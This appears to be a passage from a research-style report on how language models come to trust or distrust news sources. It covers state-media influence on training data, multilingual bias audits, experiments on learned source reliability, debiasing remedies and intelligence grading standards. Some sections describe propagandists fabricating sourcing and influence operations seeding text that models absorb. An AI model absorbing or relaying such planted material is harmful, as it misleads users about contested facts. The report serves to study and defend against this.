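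The pattern also held when the researchers compared the local-language answers with Spanish ones instead of English ones, and it held for three of the four models when they used Chinese. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same local languages, so answers in Turkmen or Vietnamese aren't simply more polite about every government.

The study shows only a correlation across countries that differ in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. When a language has few websites, official pages may make up a large share of them even if the government censors nobody. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, in consistent wording, in a language that the training data covers poorly. A smaller study of theirs found signs of a similar influence from public health agencies, which publish vaccination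 schedules in many languages, so the process that spreads propaganda can also spread sound medical advice.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

The main audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated them in 2026. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion site, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each answered 828 questions in both Chinese and English, and a panel of six models judged the answers. All nine were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Some of the nine already have successors.

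In the original audit, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so a model that refused in English and answered in Chinese would seem more favourable in Chinese, even if the Chinese answer was neutral. The new version avoids this error by leaving out any question that a model refused in either language, but this removes many of the most sensitive questions for some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

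A small gap between languages doesn't mean that a model is neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more favourable to China only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised the Chinese system. To compare models directly, the researchers judged different models' answers in the same language and combined the results with a Bradley–Terry model, as *Cross-Model Audit* explains. The method gives each competitor a strength s, such that:

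probability that A's answer is more favourable than B's = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

In a comparison with an average model, DeepSeek V4 Pro would give the more pro-China answer about 98% of the time, or at odds of about 40 to 1. One of the two judges was an older DeepSeek model, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number. Still, a difference this large in both languages probably reflects more than the web text that every developer can collect. DeepSeek chose how to train and restrict its model, and Chinese regulation applies to it directly.

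*Cross-National Audit* reports that the 37-country pattern also held in newer models. Refusal rates varied even more there, from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the models' results are based on different sets of questions.

### How strong is the case against state media?

Waight and colleagues make a convincing case that state text reaches training data and can change a model's answers. It is less clear how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers comes from state media. Ordinary Chinese writers may be more positive about China than English-language ones, even when the state hasn't scripted what they write. The version of Llama 2 trained on ordinary web pages also became more favourable, which fits this explanation. But the state influenced those pages too, because censors had removed criticism from many Chinese sites before anyone collected them.

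Later training may contribute too. If a company checks for political balance mostly in English, its model could be more careful in English. The model might also adapt its answers to the perspective a reader seems likely to want, such as a Chinese perspective for someone who writes in Chinese. Either could happen even if the model had never read a scripted article, though it would be odd for either to produce such a regular pattern across 37 countries.

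Comparing a model's answers in two scripts of the same language can narrow the possibilities. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. Lantern, which develops software for getting around censorship, summarises a 2025 study in which seven models answered identical questions in both scripts. The answers in simplified characters were more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text. A difference between mainland and other websites would explain this more easily than a preference for China among Chinese speakers in general. These results only partly match those of Waight and colleagues, since a neutral answer isn't necessarily favourable.

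The researchers say the missing comparison is a commercial model trained without any text shaped by state control. Nobody outside the companies can build one, and even the companies would struggle to identify all the affected text. The evidence supports the view that such text influences models, but without this comparison the size of the effect is unknown.

### Can a model learn which sources to rely on?

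The evidence so far concerns views that a model absorbs. To learn which sources to trust, a model has to connect a source's name with that source's record. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can produce this connection.

The researchers used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a meaningless code, so a training example might pair a question about what "xyz" did with the answer "queen". Separate documents linked the codes to names, for example by stating that xyz means Cleopatra. Each statement carried one of two random strings of letters that acted as its source, referred to here as source A and source B.

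In the first stage of training, A's statements always matched the questions and answers, and B's never did. For example, if B linked a code to Socrates, the answers about that code described someone else. In the second stage, the model read new statements from both sources about new people. All of these statements were true, and no questions in this stage could show which source to believe.

When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered better if the statement had come from A. It had learned from A's earlier record to take in more of what A said later, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for doing so. The effect was small but consistent. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size, so it could be stronger in today's much larger models.

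Next, the researchers let A be wrong sometimes and B be right sometimes. The more consistently A was right and B was wrong, the larger the effect. When A was almost always right, the model absorbed A's rare false statements more than B's rare true ones, following the source's record over the direct evidence in the questions and answers about the person described. Similarly, an outlet's name outweighed an article's sourcing in *Brand-as-Memory*, though in the A and B experiment the researchers know exactly where the trust came from.

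However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind a code, it did better with statements from a completely new source than with statements from source A. They couldn't explain the difference, but it disappeared when they combined both stages of training into one, which suggests that the order of training matters.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on a source, but its sources were random strings with near-perfect records, not real news outlets. A's statements also only had to agree with the other training text to count as reliable. On the web, a source can agree with most other pages and still be wrong. If a ministry's phrases fill the political pages in some language, the state agency that publishes them will agree closely with those pages. Ordinary training could then teach a model to rely on the agency for the same reason that Pythia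 relied on A. If this guess is right, a model that absorbs a government's views might also learn to trust its media.

#### Source labels in training text

A model can learn an outlet's record only if its training text identifies the outlet. If a developer keeps an article but discards its web address, the outlet's name may appear only in the article's text, or not at all. The random strings in this experiment worked as source labels even when an ordinary sentence followed them, such as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra". Adding the outlet's name or address to each article might have a similar effect.

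When the label came after the statement, its effect disappeared in the test that asked directly for names and weakened in the test that used other questions. A model might learn less from an outlet's name at the foot of an article than from the same name at the top. Labels could also do harm, because a model that learns to trust an outlet might learn its mistakes more readily, as happened with A's.

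### Where do the rankings of real outlets come from?

For real outlets, researchers can't see the record a model learned from, so they have to infer it from the model's preferences. Khan and colleagues tested whether models favour outlets whose names often appear near talk of good journalism. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten widely used collections of pretraining text. The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks.

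This rules out only a crude version of the idea, since an article that accuses Fox News of violating journalistic standards adds to the outlet's count just as praise would. A better test would separate praise from criticism, or check whether other outlets cite a report as fact or correct it. Models may also have learned from text outside these ten collections, especially commercial models whose training data is secret.

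Khan and colleagues also compared two models that both started from Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the other on answers from its R1 reasoning model. Their preferences for sources differed markedly. Since the two models share their pretraining, the difference must come from post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers.

The DeepSeek version was the only version whose news outlets all scored close to 50%. This doesn't show that DeepSeek's training taught the model to trust different outlets, because a model that still ranked outlets in the same way but applied the ranking less consistently would produce the same scores. Post-training may have changed how much the model acts on its trust without changing which outlets it trusts.

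The models with strong preferences mostly agreed on how to rank sources, even though different companies had made them. Khan and colleagues suggest that shared web data may be the reason. Park and Kim found that post-trained models reacted more strongly to outlet names than models with only pretraining. These results suggest that models learn most of the ranking in pretraining, and that post-training strengthens or weakens its effect. This is a reasonable guess, but Khan and colleagues leave the causes open, and two models with the same base are too few to settle the question.

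#### Does the pretraining text explain differences between models?

*Brand-as-Memory* claims that among models of the same size, the pretraining text matters more than the number of parameters for how strongly an outlet's name affects the credibility score. Liao and Cao base this on two image-reading models with about 7 billion parameters each. The eight outlets' scores spanned 10.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 2.3 in LLaVA-OneVision 7B.

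The comparison can't support that conclusion. Two models of the same size can differ in their pretraining text, image processing and later training, and Liao and Cao provide no data on either model's pretraining text. They also warn that raw scores aren't comparable between models, because each model spreads its scores over a different scale. LLaVA-OneVision's smaller range might therefore reflect weaker trust in famous outlets, or only a general tendency to give less extreme scores.

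A third model, InternVL3-8B, had a range of 4.6 points, less than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, though both appear to build on the same language model, Qwen2.5 7B, which would give them the same initial text training. If so, the gap must come from what their developers did afterwards or from the scale of the scores. LLaVA-OneVision appears to use Qwen2, the previous version from the same company, so its text training may have been similar too.

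The same paper offers better evidence that a model's trust in an outlet is separate from the views it has absorbed. Liao and Cao translated their articles and question into Chinese and Spanish but kept the outlets' names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked the eight outlets in almost the same order in both languages as in English, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. The range shrank to about 7 points in Chinese, so the names had less effect there. In Waight and colleagues' audits, by contrast, changing the language changed how favourably models described China. However, Liao and Cao's outlets were all British or American, and a model's trust in Xinhua might depend much more on the language of the question.

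## Can models be made to weigh sources better?

Researchers can make a model less biased towards certain sources or repeated text by instructing it, retraining it, altering its internal activity or controlling what it reads. Few of their tests measure whether the model's answers also become more accurate. Reducing a bias doesn't guarantee that, because an outlet's name and the number of outlets that agree are sometimes good evidence of whether a claim is true.

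### Telling the model what to ignore

The cheapest remedy is an extra sentence in the model's instructions. The results range from almost nothing to a very large effect.

| Test | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: choose one of three news articles | Set aside preconceptions about outlets and judge only the article's quality | Little change, and sometimes a stronger preference for left-leaning and centrist coverage |
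| Schuster and colleagues: choose between conflicting tables | Assess the sources behind each answer and don't let repetition influence the choice | Weaker repetition bias, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources |
| *Brand-as-Memory*: judge a news page | Weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore who published it | The gap between trusted and distrusted outlets fell by 89% |
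| Song and colleagues: choose between two products | The website has no bearing on the price | Almost no change |
| Song and colleagues: choose between two products | The less favoured retailer is usually cheap | The favoured retailer's product lost 7.4 to 22.5 percentage points |

Khan and colleagues suggest that models adjust readily when given a goal, but not when told to disregard a preference they already have. They base this on a second experiment, in which models chose between Amazon sellers. Telling GPT-4.1 nano to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%, and telling it to prioritise speed raised its choice of the fastest from 53.9% to 69.3%.

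The two shopping instructions from Song and colleagues fit this explanation. The first only told the agent that its assumption was unfounded, while the second gave it a different one to use.

The instruction that worked in *Brand-as-Memory* was almost the same as the one that failed for Khan and colleagues. Both told the model to ignore the outlet and look at the evidence. The results probably differed because of the tasks. Liao and Cao's articles were either clearly well sourced or clearly poorly sourced, so a model that looked at the evidence could easily see the difference. Khan and colleagues used real coverage of the same event from three outlets, where the quality of the evidence may have differed much less.

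Liao and Cao's question was about the news source rather than the article. Telling the model to ignore the outlet changed what the question was about, so part of the 89% may reflect a clearer question rather than a less biased model. Testing their instruction on Khan and colleagues' articles, with the outlets' names swapped, would help separate these explanations.

The instruction can also make an agent more vulnerable to fabricated sourcing. In Liao and Cao's test, it worked as intended on a poorly sourced article under a trusted name, whose score fell from +1.58 (mild trust) to −6.67 (firm rejection). But a propagandist can fabricate good sourcing, as R-FBI reportedly does. An agent that judged such an article only by the evidence in its text would ignore the publisher's reputation, which is one of the best reasons to doubt it.

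Asking a model to assess its sources before it answers may help very little. In *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to measure how models handle conflicting evidence, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents and then rewrote its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

#### Supplying the missing fact

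Agents in Song and colleagues' shopping searches sometimes guessed from the retailer's reputation when an item had no listed price. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, all five models chose the favoured website's product less often. The drop ranged from 2.8 points for Qwen3.5 27B to 28.3 points for Tulu 3 8B.

This is a better remedy than telling the agent that the other retailer is cheap, because that statement may be false and using it requires knowing in advance which retailer the agent disfavours. However, neither remedy removed the preference. Qwen3.5 27B chose the favoured website's product 96.4% of the time without either remedy, about 94% of the time with the price and 74% with the statement about the other retailer. An unbiased agent would have chosen it 50% of the time.

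For a news agent, the equivalent of the missing price might be an independent map of the front or a second reporter's account. An agent that searched for one before answering could rely less on the outlet's name. Nobody seems to have tested this on conflicting news reports.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove repetition bias by training. They used two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a teacher and a student. They kept the teacher fixed and trained the student to give the teacher's original answer even when a table appeared twice.

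Each training example came in two versions. In one, a newspaper and a private person, for instance, each had a table, and the tables disagreed on one fact. The other version was the same except that one table appeared again. The training minimised a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the desired behaviour:

L = λ · D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

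D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. The first part of the loss keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second part penalises the student for changing its answer when its input includes a copy. Schuster and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so the second part counts four times as much as the first.

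With two possible answers, if the teacher gives one of them probability p and the student gives it probability q, the divergence is:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 0.60. The student also gives it 0.60 when each table appears once, but only 0.30 when the private person's table appears twice. The first part of the loss is then 0, the second is 0.8 × 0.19, and the total is about 0.15. If training raises the student's 0.30 to 0.55, the loss falls to about 0.004. It reaches 0 when repeating the table no longer changes the student's probability.

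The researchers trained the student on 1,500 examples built from just 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. They then ran another 200 steps with only the first part of the loss, to restore more of the original preferences. They tested the student on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as the sources. The results below are averages over seven training runs.

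| Measure (points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift when the unsourced table appears twice | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift when the social media table appears twice | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Repetition bias fell by 79.2% in the comparison with unsourced tables and by 78.3% in the comparison with social media. The model kept about 72.5% of its preference for government over no source, and its preference for government over social media grew. The preference over social media was now slightly larger than the remaining shift from repetition, so on average the model still narrowly favored the government source when the social media claim was repeated.

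These figures come from combining the training with an instruction to assess the sources' credibility, so the training alone doesn't account for all of the improvement. Each training run takes less than an hour on one graphics card, but only someone with access to the model's weights can use the method. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether it works outside their artificial setting. They also point out that a program could have deleted the duplicate tables instead, though that would be much harder with real news stories that share a source but not their wording.

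A deeper problem for news is that in every training example, the correct response to repeated text was to change nothing, so the student was never trained on a case in which agreement should count. A model trained this way might dismiss independent witnesses' accounts as copies if they described an event in similar words. Adding examples of such accounts could address this.

The student also learned to keep the teacher's preferences, including any flawed ones. If the teacher gives too much weight to a ministry, the student will too, and repeating a contrary claim will do less to change that.

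### Balancing the examples

Song and colleagues tried to remove the preference itself using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. In their pairs, the better response chose the product that met more of the user's requirements.

Rewarding a model only for choosing the better product can still teach it to favor a particular website. In one experiment, researchers gave real products made-up website names and put one name on the better product in 80% of the training pairs. After 5,000 pairs, three small models chose that website's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good, because they had learned to use the name as a shortcut.

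The researchers then used the same method to remove an existing preference for Amazon. Before training, the models chose Amazon's product over an equally good one from eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 53.7% to 62.7% of the time. The results depended on how often Amazon had the better product in training.

| Share of training pairs in which Amazon had the better product | Amazon chosen when the products were equally good |
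|---|---|
| 80% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 20% | 17.7–25.3% |

A developer who trains a model to choose better news reports could accidentally introduce the same shortcut if most of the better reports in the training data come from a few famous outlets. Drawing the better reports equally from each outlet would prevent that, but it would also teach the model that Reuters and a tabloid are equally likely to be right. That may be reasonable for shopping, but an outlet's record is part of the evidence for a news report, and training the model to ignore it could make the agent less accurate.

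### Turning down trust inside the model

Liao and Cao reduced the effect of outlets' names without retraining the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, to find a feature associated with low credibility. They added this feature to the model's activity at layer 20 while the model read pages from trusted outlets.

The gap between trusted and distrusted outlets fell by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. The score of a poorly sourced article under a trusted outlet's name fell from +1.58 to −0.76, which changed the model's answer from yes to no. The model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the quality of the sourcing. A stronger push almost closed the gap between outlets. Pushing on the same feature also lowered the scores of outlets that the researchers hadn't used to find it, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, but by less.

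The one-sentence instruction reduced the gap by more than twice as much, and it made the model more sensitive to the sourcing instead of less. The advantage of steering, as this technique is called, is that a developer can set its strength precisely and doesn't have to rely on the model following an instruction. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, and Liao and Cao tested it on only one image-reading model, with 7 billion parameters.

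Steering also can't correct a mistake about one outlet, because the feature lowers the scores of trusted outlets together. The model gave the *Daily Mail* a mildly positive score, although MBFC rates the paper's credibility as low. Using the feature to lower that score would lower Reuters's score too. Liao and Cao don't recommend removing the model's trust in outlets altogether.

### Blocking sites

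A company can also stop an agent from seeing certain sites. GDI tested this on Claude Sonnet 5 with a list of 191 sites, using questions about data voids. Blocking the listed sites reduced the number of answers whose search results included them from 30 of 34 to one.

The list worked as a filter, but it didn't clearly improve the answers. GDI reports that 10 answers agreed with the false or contested claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 34 answers per condition, the test could detect only a change of roughly 20 percentage points or more, so blocking may still have a smaller benefit.

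Blocking sites is likely to help only a little in a data void, because removing the sites that make a claim doesn't add one that refutes it, and other sites may repeat the claim. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* likewise attributes the problem to a shortage of credible coverage, which a blocking list can't fix. Ideally, an agent left with no good sources would say that it couldn't confirm the claim.

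Blocking could even make some answers worse. Claude's careful answer about Volnoye depended on seeing that every report came from TASS or Sputnik. If a blocklist had hidden those outlets, Claude might have found the claim only on a lesser-known site that didn't mention the ministry.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes a test in which the company added two of its own datasets to commercial models as safeguards against false claims from Russian influence operations. Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said the datasets "completely eliminated" false claims from the responses. The ten leading chatbots had repeated Russian disinformation in a fifth of their responses to the same prompts.

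NewsGuard sells this data. If the datasets already covered the claims in the prompts, the test shows that a model can look up a known falsehood, which is useful but unsurprising. It wouldn't show how the model handles a claim too new to be in the datasets.

### Scoring sources before the model reads them

A less drastic approach is to keep all the documents but tell the model or the search system how credible each one is. In 2024 Pan and colleagues trained models to use information about credibility as they write, according to Schuster and colleagues. The same year, Hwang and colleagues introduced a retrieval system that accounts for how reliable sources are, as Khan and colleagues note. Newer systems differ mainly in what they score and when they score it.

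*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reorders search results using a reliability value for each source, so that more reliable sources come first. The values were set by hand, and on some queries the system did worse than ordinary search. The test was too small to establish statistical significance, and it did not include attackers who put a reliable source's label on misleading content. *CrEst* (2025) instead estimates credibility through weak supervision, which means learning from rough labels that are easy to produce.

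*ArbGraph* (2026) scores claims instead of sources. It gives each claim a credibility score between 0 and 1 and maps which claims conflict. Then it repeatedly picks the most important conflicts, giving priority to pairs of claims that are both credible and close in score, and adjusts the scores using related evidence. If the evidence is too thin to decide, it holds back the change. Only claims that end up with high scores go to the model that writes the answer. A report from an unknown local paper could score well if other evidence supported it. But in a data void, most of the related evidence may come from the same interested party.

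*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) adds the model's own knowledge to the comparison. Its system first writes out what the model learned in training, removes irrelevant material from the retrieved documents, and has a smaller model check everything for conflicts before the main model answers. This should help with settled facts but could hurt with breaking news, where a true report may conflict with the model's knowledge only because the world has changed since its training.

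Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, focus on when a model should decline to answer. Their system converts each retrieved passage into a quantity of evidence for each possible answer. Depending on the overall uncertainty, the model then answers directly, describes the conflict or abstains. In the standard version of this mathematics, with K possible answers:

uncertainty = K / (K + total evidence)

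For a question with two answers, such as whether a city has fallen, one report that counts as one unit of evidence gives an uncertainty of 2/3, or 0.67, which is a good reason to abstain. If ten copies of the report each count as one unit, the uncertainty falls to 2/12, or 0.17, and the system might answer with confidence. Any method that adds up evidence in this way still has to trace reports to their origin first, so that it doesn't count copies as separate evidence.

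### Who decides which sources are credible?

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide how a model should weigh sources, and that decision does not follow from the technical results. Schuster and colleagues trained their model to keep its existing preferences, while Song and colleagues trained theirs to treat retailers equally. NewsGuard and GDI rely on their own judgments about which sites and claims to distrust.

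Expert ratings have the advantage of being explicit. A reader can look up why a rater marked an outlet down and dispute the decision, but nobody can inspect the reasons for a preference that a model learned from billions of web pages. A developer who refuses to use any ratings still ends up with a model that ranks outlets, in an order the developer didn't choose.

Schuster and colleagues warn against a fixed ranking of sources. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that powerful interests can capture or lobby them, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official accounts that keep them from being heard. In a dispute over deaths in police custody, for example, a model that always ranked the police above a former prisoner could repeatedly side with the party with the most reason to hide what happened.

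The raters are also parties to political disputes. According to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Global Disinformation Index*, GDI has faced scrutiny over alleged political bias, and its funders include technology companies that license its exclusion list. GDI therefore has a financial interest in the kind of remedy it tested, though it reported that the list hadn't changed the answers.

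The dispute has reached governments and courts. The United States barred Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), from travelling to the country. In July 2026 GDI welcomed a federal court's decision to stay the immigration policy behind the ban. A company that built GDI's ratings into its agent would be drawn into the dispute, although neither the allegations nor the ban shows that the ratings are wrong.

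Small outlets have a different complaint, because an agent that ranks unrated sites low will seldom show readers a new local paper, even an accurate one. Song and colleagues warn that the effect could compound if developers train later models on agents' choices, because favoured sources would gain still more visibility. Treating unrated outlets as average would be fairer to them, but it would also help a propagandist who can set up a new site every week.

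Khan and colleagues would let users see an agent's source preferences and adjust or override them. This avoids a single ranking for everyone and suits a researcher who wants to read state media. But many people would probably give more weight to the outlets they already agree with. Yang and Menczer found that one sentence about political identity was enough to shift models' ratings towards that side, so this control could easily produce a different version of the news for each party.

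Developers might provoke less dispute if they rated outlets more narrowly, by estimating how often an outlet's past claims of a particular kind turned out to be true, such as claims that an army had captured a town. People who disagree about a newspaper's politics can still agree on whether the town fell. These estimates would also show when a source is reliable on one subject but not another, which a single score hides. Someone would still have to choose which claims to check, and many outlets would have made too few claims of a given kind to judge.

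AI companies have said little publicly that would settle whether models can be made to weigh sources better. When the Demos audit found that models repeated R-FBI's claims, OpenAI said ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content, and that the company works to detect covert influence campaigns. Mistral said it takes disinformation extremely seriously and keeps improving its defences. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, reported both statements, citing The Observer, in *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* ("Study: AI reproduces Russian fakes").

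Neither statement explains how the company ranks one source above another, or whose ratings it uses, if any. Outsiders have to infer the policy from the answers. When Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia shortly before the Latvian election, the auditors saw the change but could only guess at the reason.

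## What does this mean for AI used in intelligence analysis?

Intelligence analysts are supposed to judge a source and its claim separately, a rule that would prevent several of the errors in the news experiments. Language models often let one judgment affect the other, and so do analysts. Agencies already use language models for processing, summarising and drafting, but the few public tests on intelligence tasks don't measure how well a model grades a report. Most conclusions about this ability are therefore inferred from experiments on news.

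### Two grades for each report

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). An officer gives each incoming report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
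| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, while the number depends on how well the claim fits what is already known and, above all, on whether an independent source confirms it. The analyst who uses the report is often not the officer who graded it, and may know little about the source beyond the letter.

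F and 6 are not the worst grades. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) explains that an officer gives an F when there is no evidence for judging the source, either because it is new or because it has never supplied relevant information. An unfamiliar local news site should therefore start at F. This avoids both inventing a reputation for the site and marking it down for having none, as models did in Eldifrawi and colleagues' tests.

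A single letter grade per source is still crude, because a source can be more reliable on some subjects than others. TASS might deserve a B for reporting what Russian officials said and an E for reporting where the front line runs.

### A true claim from a poor source

Suppose an anonymous Telegram channel posts that a railway bridge behind the front has collapsed. Only seven of the channel's last thirty checkable claims were true, so an officer grades it E. A satellite image taken the next morning shows a gap in the bridge. The channel posted before the image was taken, so it can't have copied the image. The image independently confirms the claim, which makes the report an E1.

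Bayes' rule shows why the combination makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a collapse was 20% before either report, or odds of 0.25. The channel would post the claim with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, a ratio of 1.25. The image would show a gap with probability 0.9 if the bridge had collapsed and 0.03 if it had not, a ratio of 30.

odds = 0.25 × 1.25 × 30 ≈ 9.4

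probability of collapse = 9.4 / 10.4 ≈ 90%

The image alone would make the claim 88% likely, so the channel adds almost nothing. The claim is very probably true, but the channel is still a poor source.

A model that merges the two grades into a single impression of trust may discard a true report about a supply line because the channel has a poor record. It may also accept the channel's next post because this report was confirmed, even though, with the same starting odds and no image, that post would have only a 24% chance of being true.

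Averaging the grades hides the differences between E1, C3 and A5, which all come out in the middle but call for different responses. With an E1 report, the analyst can use the fact while still distrusting the source. A C3 report needs more evidence. In an A5 report, a trusted source says something improbable, so the analyst should ask whether someone deceived the source or mistranslated the report.

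Separate grades are also easier to correct. If the image turns out to show a different bridge, the officer changes the 1 and leaves the E alone. With a merged score, nobody can tell how much of it came from the image.

### One man, a hundred reports

Grade 1 is only as reliable as the check that the confirming sources are independent. The best-known failure of that check came before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed on his account but did not let American intelligence question him directly before the war. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims.

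In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council about four human sources on the laboratories. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence about the laboratories had come from one of them, Curveball, and that he was a fabricator. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied. Another of the four was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in 2002.

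This mistake happened without a network of fake websites. A hundred reports from one engineer still come from one source, so they can't raise his claim to a credibility rating of 1, however detailed they are. American analysts also lacked a good basis for assigning a letter to his reliability, because they had no direct access to him and no established record to check.

### What the American directives require

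The September 11 attacks and the faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to pass a law in 2004 that requires checks on how intelligence reports express uncertainty, according to the National Intelligence University. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, put the requirement into a directive known as ICD 203. Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts who state a likelihood must use one of two fixed sets of terms. This is the more familiar set:

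| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the table's terms, the 16% in the simplified Kostiantynivka example would be "very unlikely", and the 90% for the bridge would be "very likely". If an agent writes "Russia may have captured the city", the word "may" could correspond to almost any probability in the table.

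Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. They must not state both in the same sentence. For example, an analyst could write that a capture is very unlikely, then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because it rests on one video.

Separating confidence from probability has its own problems. The National Intelligence University notes that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies have used them inconsistently. Kelly and colleagues add that the two can't be fully independent, because an analyst who assigns a probability of 99% can hardly have low confidence in that judgment.

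A companion directive, ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a brief description of what affects each source's quality, such as its access, motives, and possible bias or deception. Analysts should cite the most original source they can use. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which matter most and which meaningfully support or contradict each other.

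This nearly specifies a good answer about news. Five sites that carry one ministry's announcement would appear as a single source, the ministry. Claude's answer about Volnoye, which traced every report it had found to the Russian defence ministry, is close to what such a summary should contain. Analysts must also keep a record of sources that can change, such as web posts, for at least a year. An agent that stores only its notes on a Telegram post would fail this requirement if the post was later deleted.

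### What agencies use language models for

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in an April 2026 speech that the agency ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency would build AI assistants into its analysis platforms to draft key judgments, flag trends and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He said the assistants "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

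News accounts differ on how much the CIA's first report depended on AI. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement, which goes further than Defense One's account. Neither article identifies the report's subject or sources, so outsiders can't tell whether the system had to choose between conflicting accounts or only summarised material people had already checked.

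The experiments on news matter most for open-source intelligence, which draws on public material such as news sites and Telegram. ODNI wants analysts to treat open-source intelligence as a "first resort" and issued rules for citing it in December 2024, Federal News Network reported. The rules also cover AI services and call on agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source material. Britain's MI6 was also using AI by 2024, according to Semafor.

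Intelligence agencies are under strong pressure to adopt AI quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in June, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article for the CIA's journal, that the agencies could become obsolete if they don't change.

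Evaluation hasn't kept up. A US Air Force intelligence unit has proposed research into how to verify that a model complies with ICD 203, including whether its statements can be traced to their sources (Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*). *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey that favours using these systems, argues that capable systems also need proven reliability and a record of where each piece of information came from.

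### Tests on wars and threat reports

Published tests of a model using the Admiralty code are hard to find, if any exist. The closest tests give models conflicting information about a war, but they don't measure how well models apply the code.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 136 military scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. Each model recommended a course of action, which three AI judges scored from 0 to 1 on target selection, use of resources, timing and protection of its own forces. The researchers then repeated the scenarios with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the information removed, or with those shares of the key facts replaced by conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

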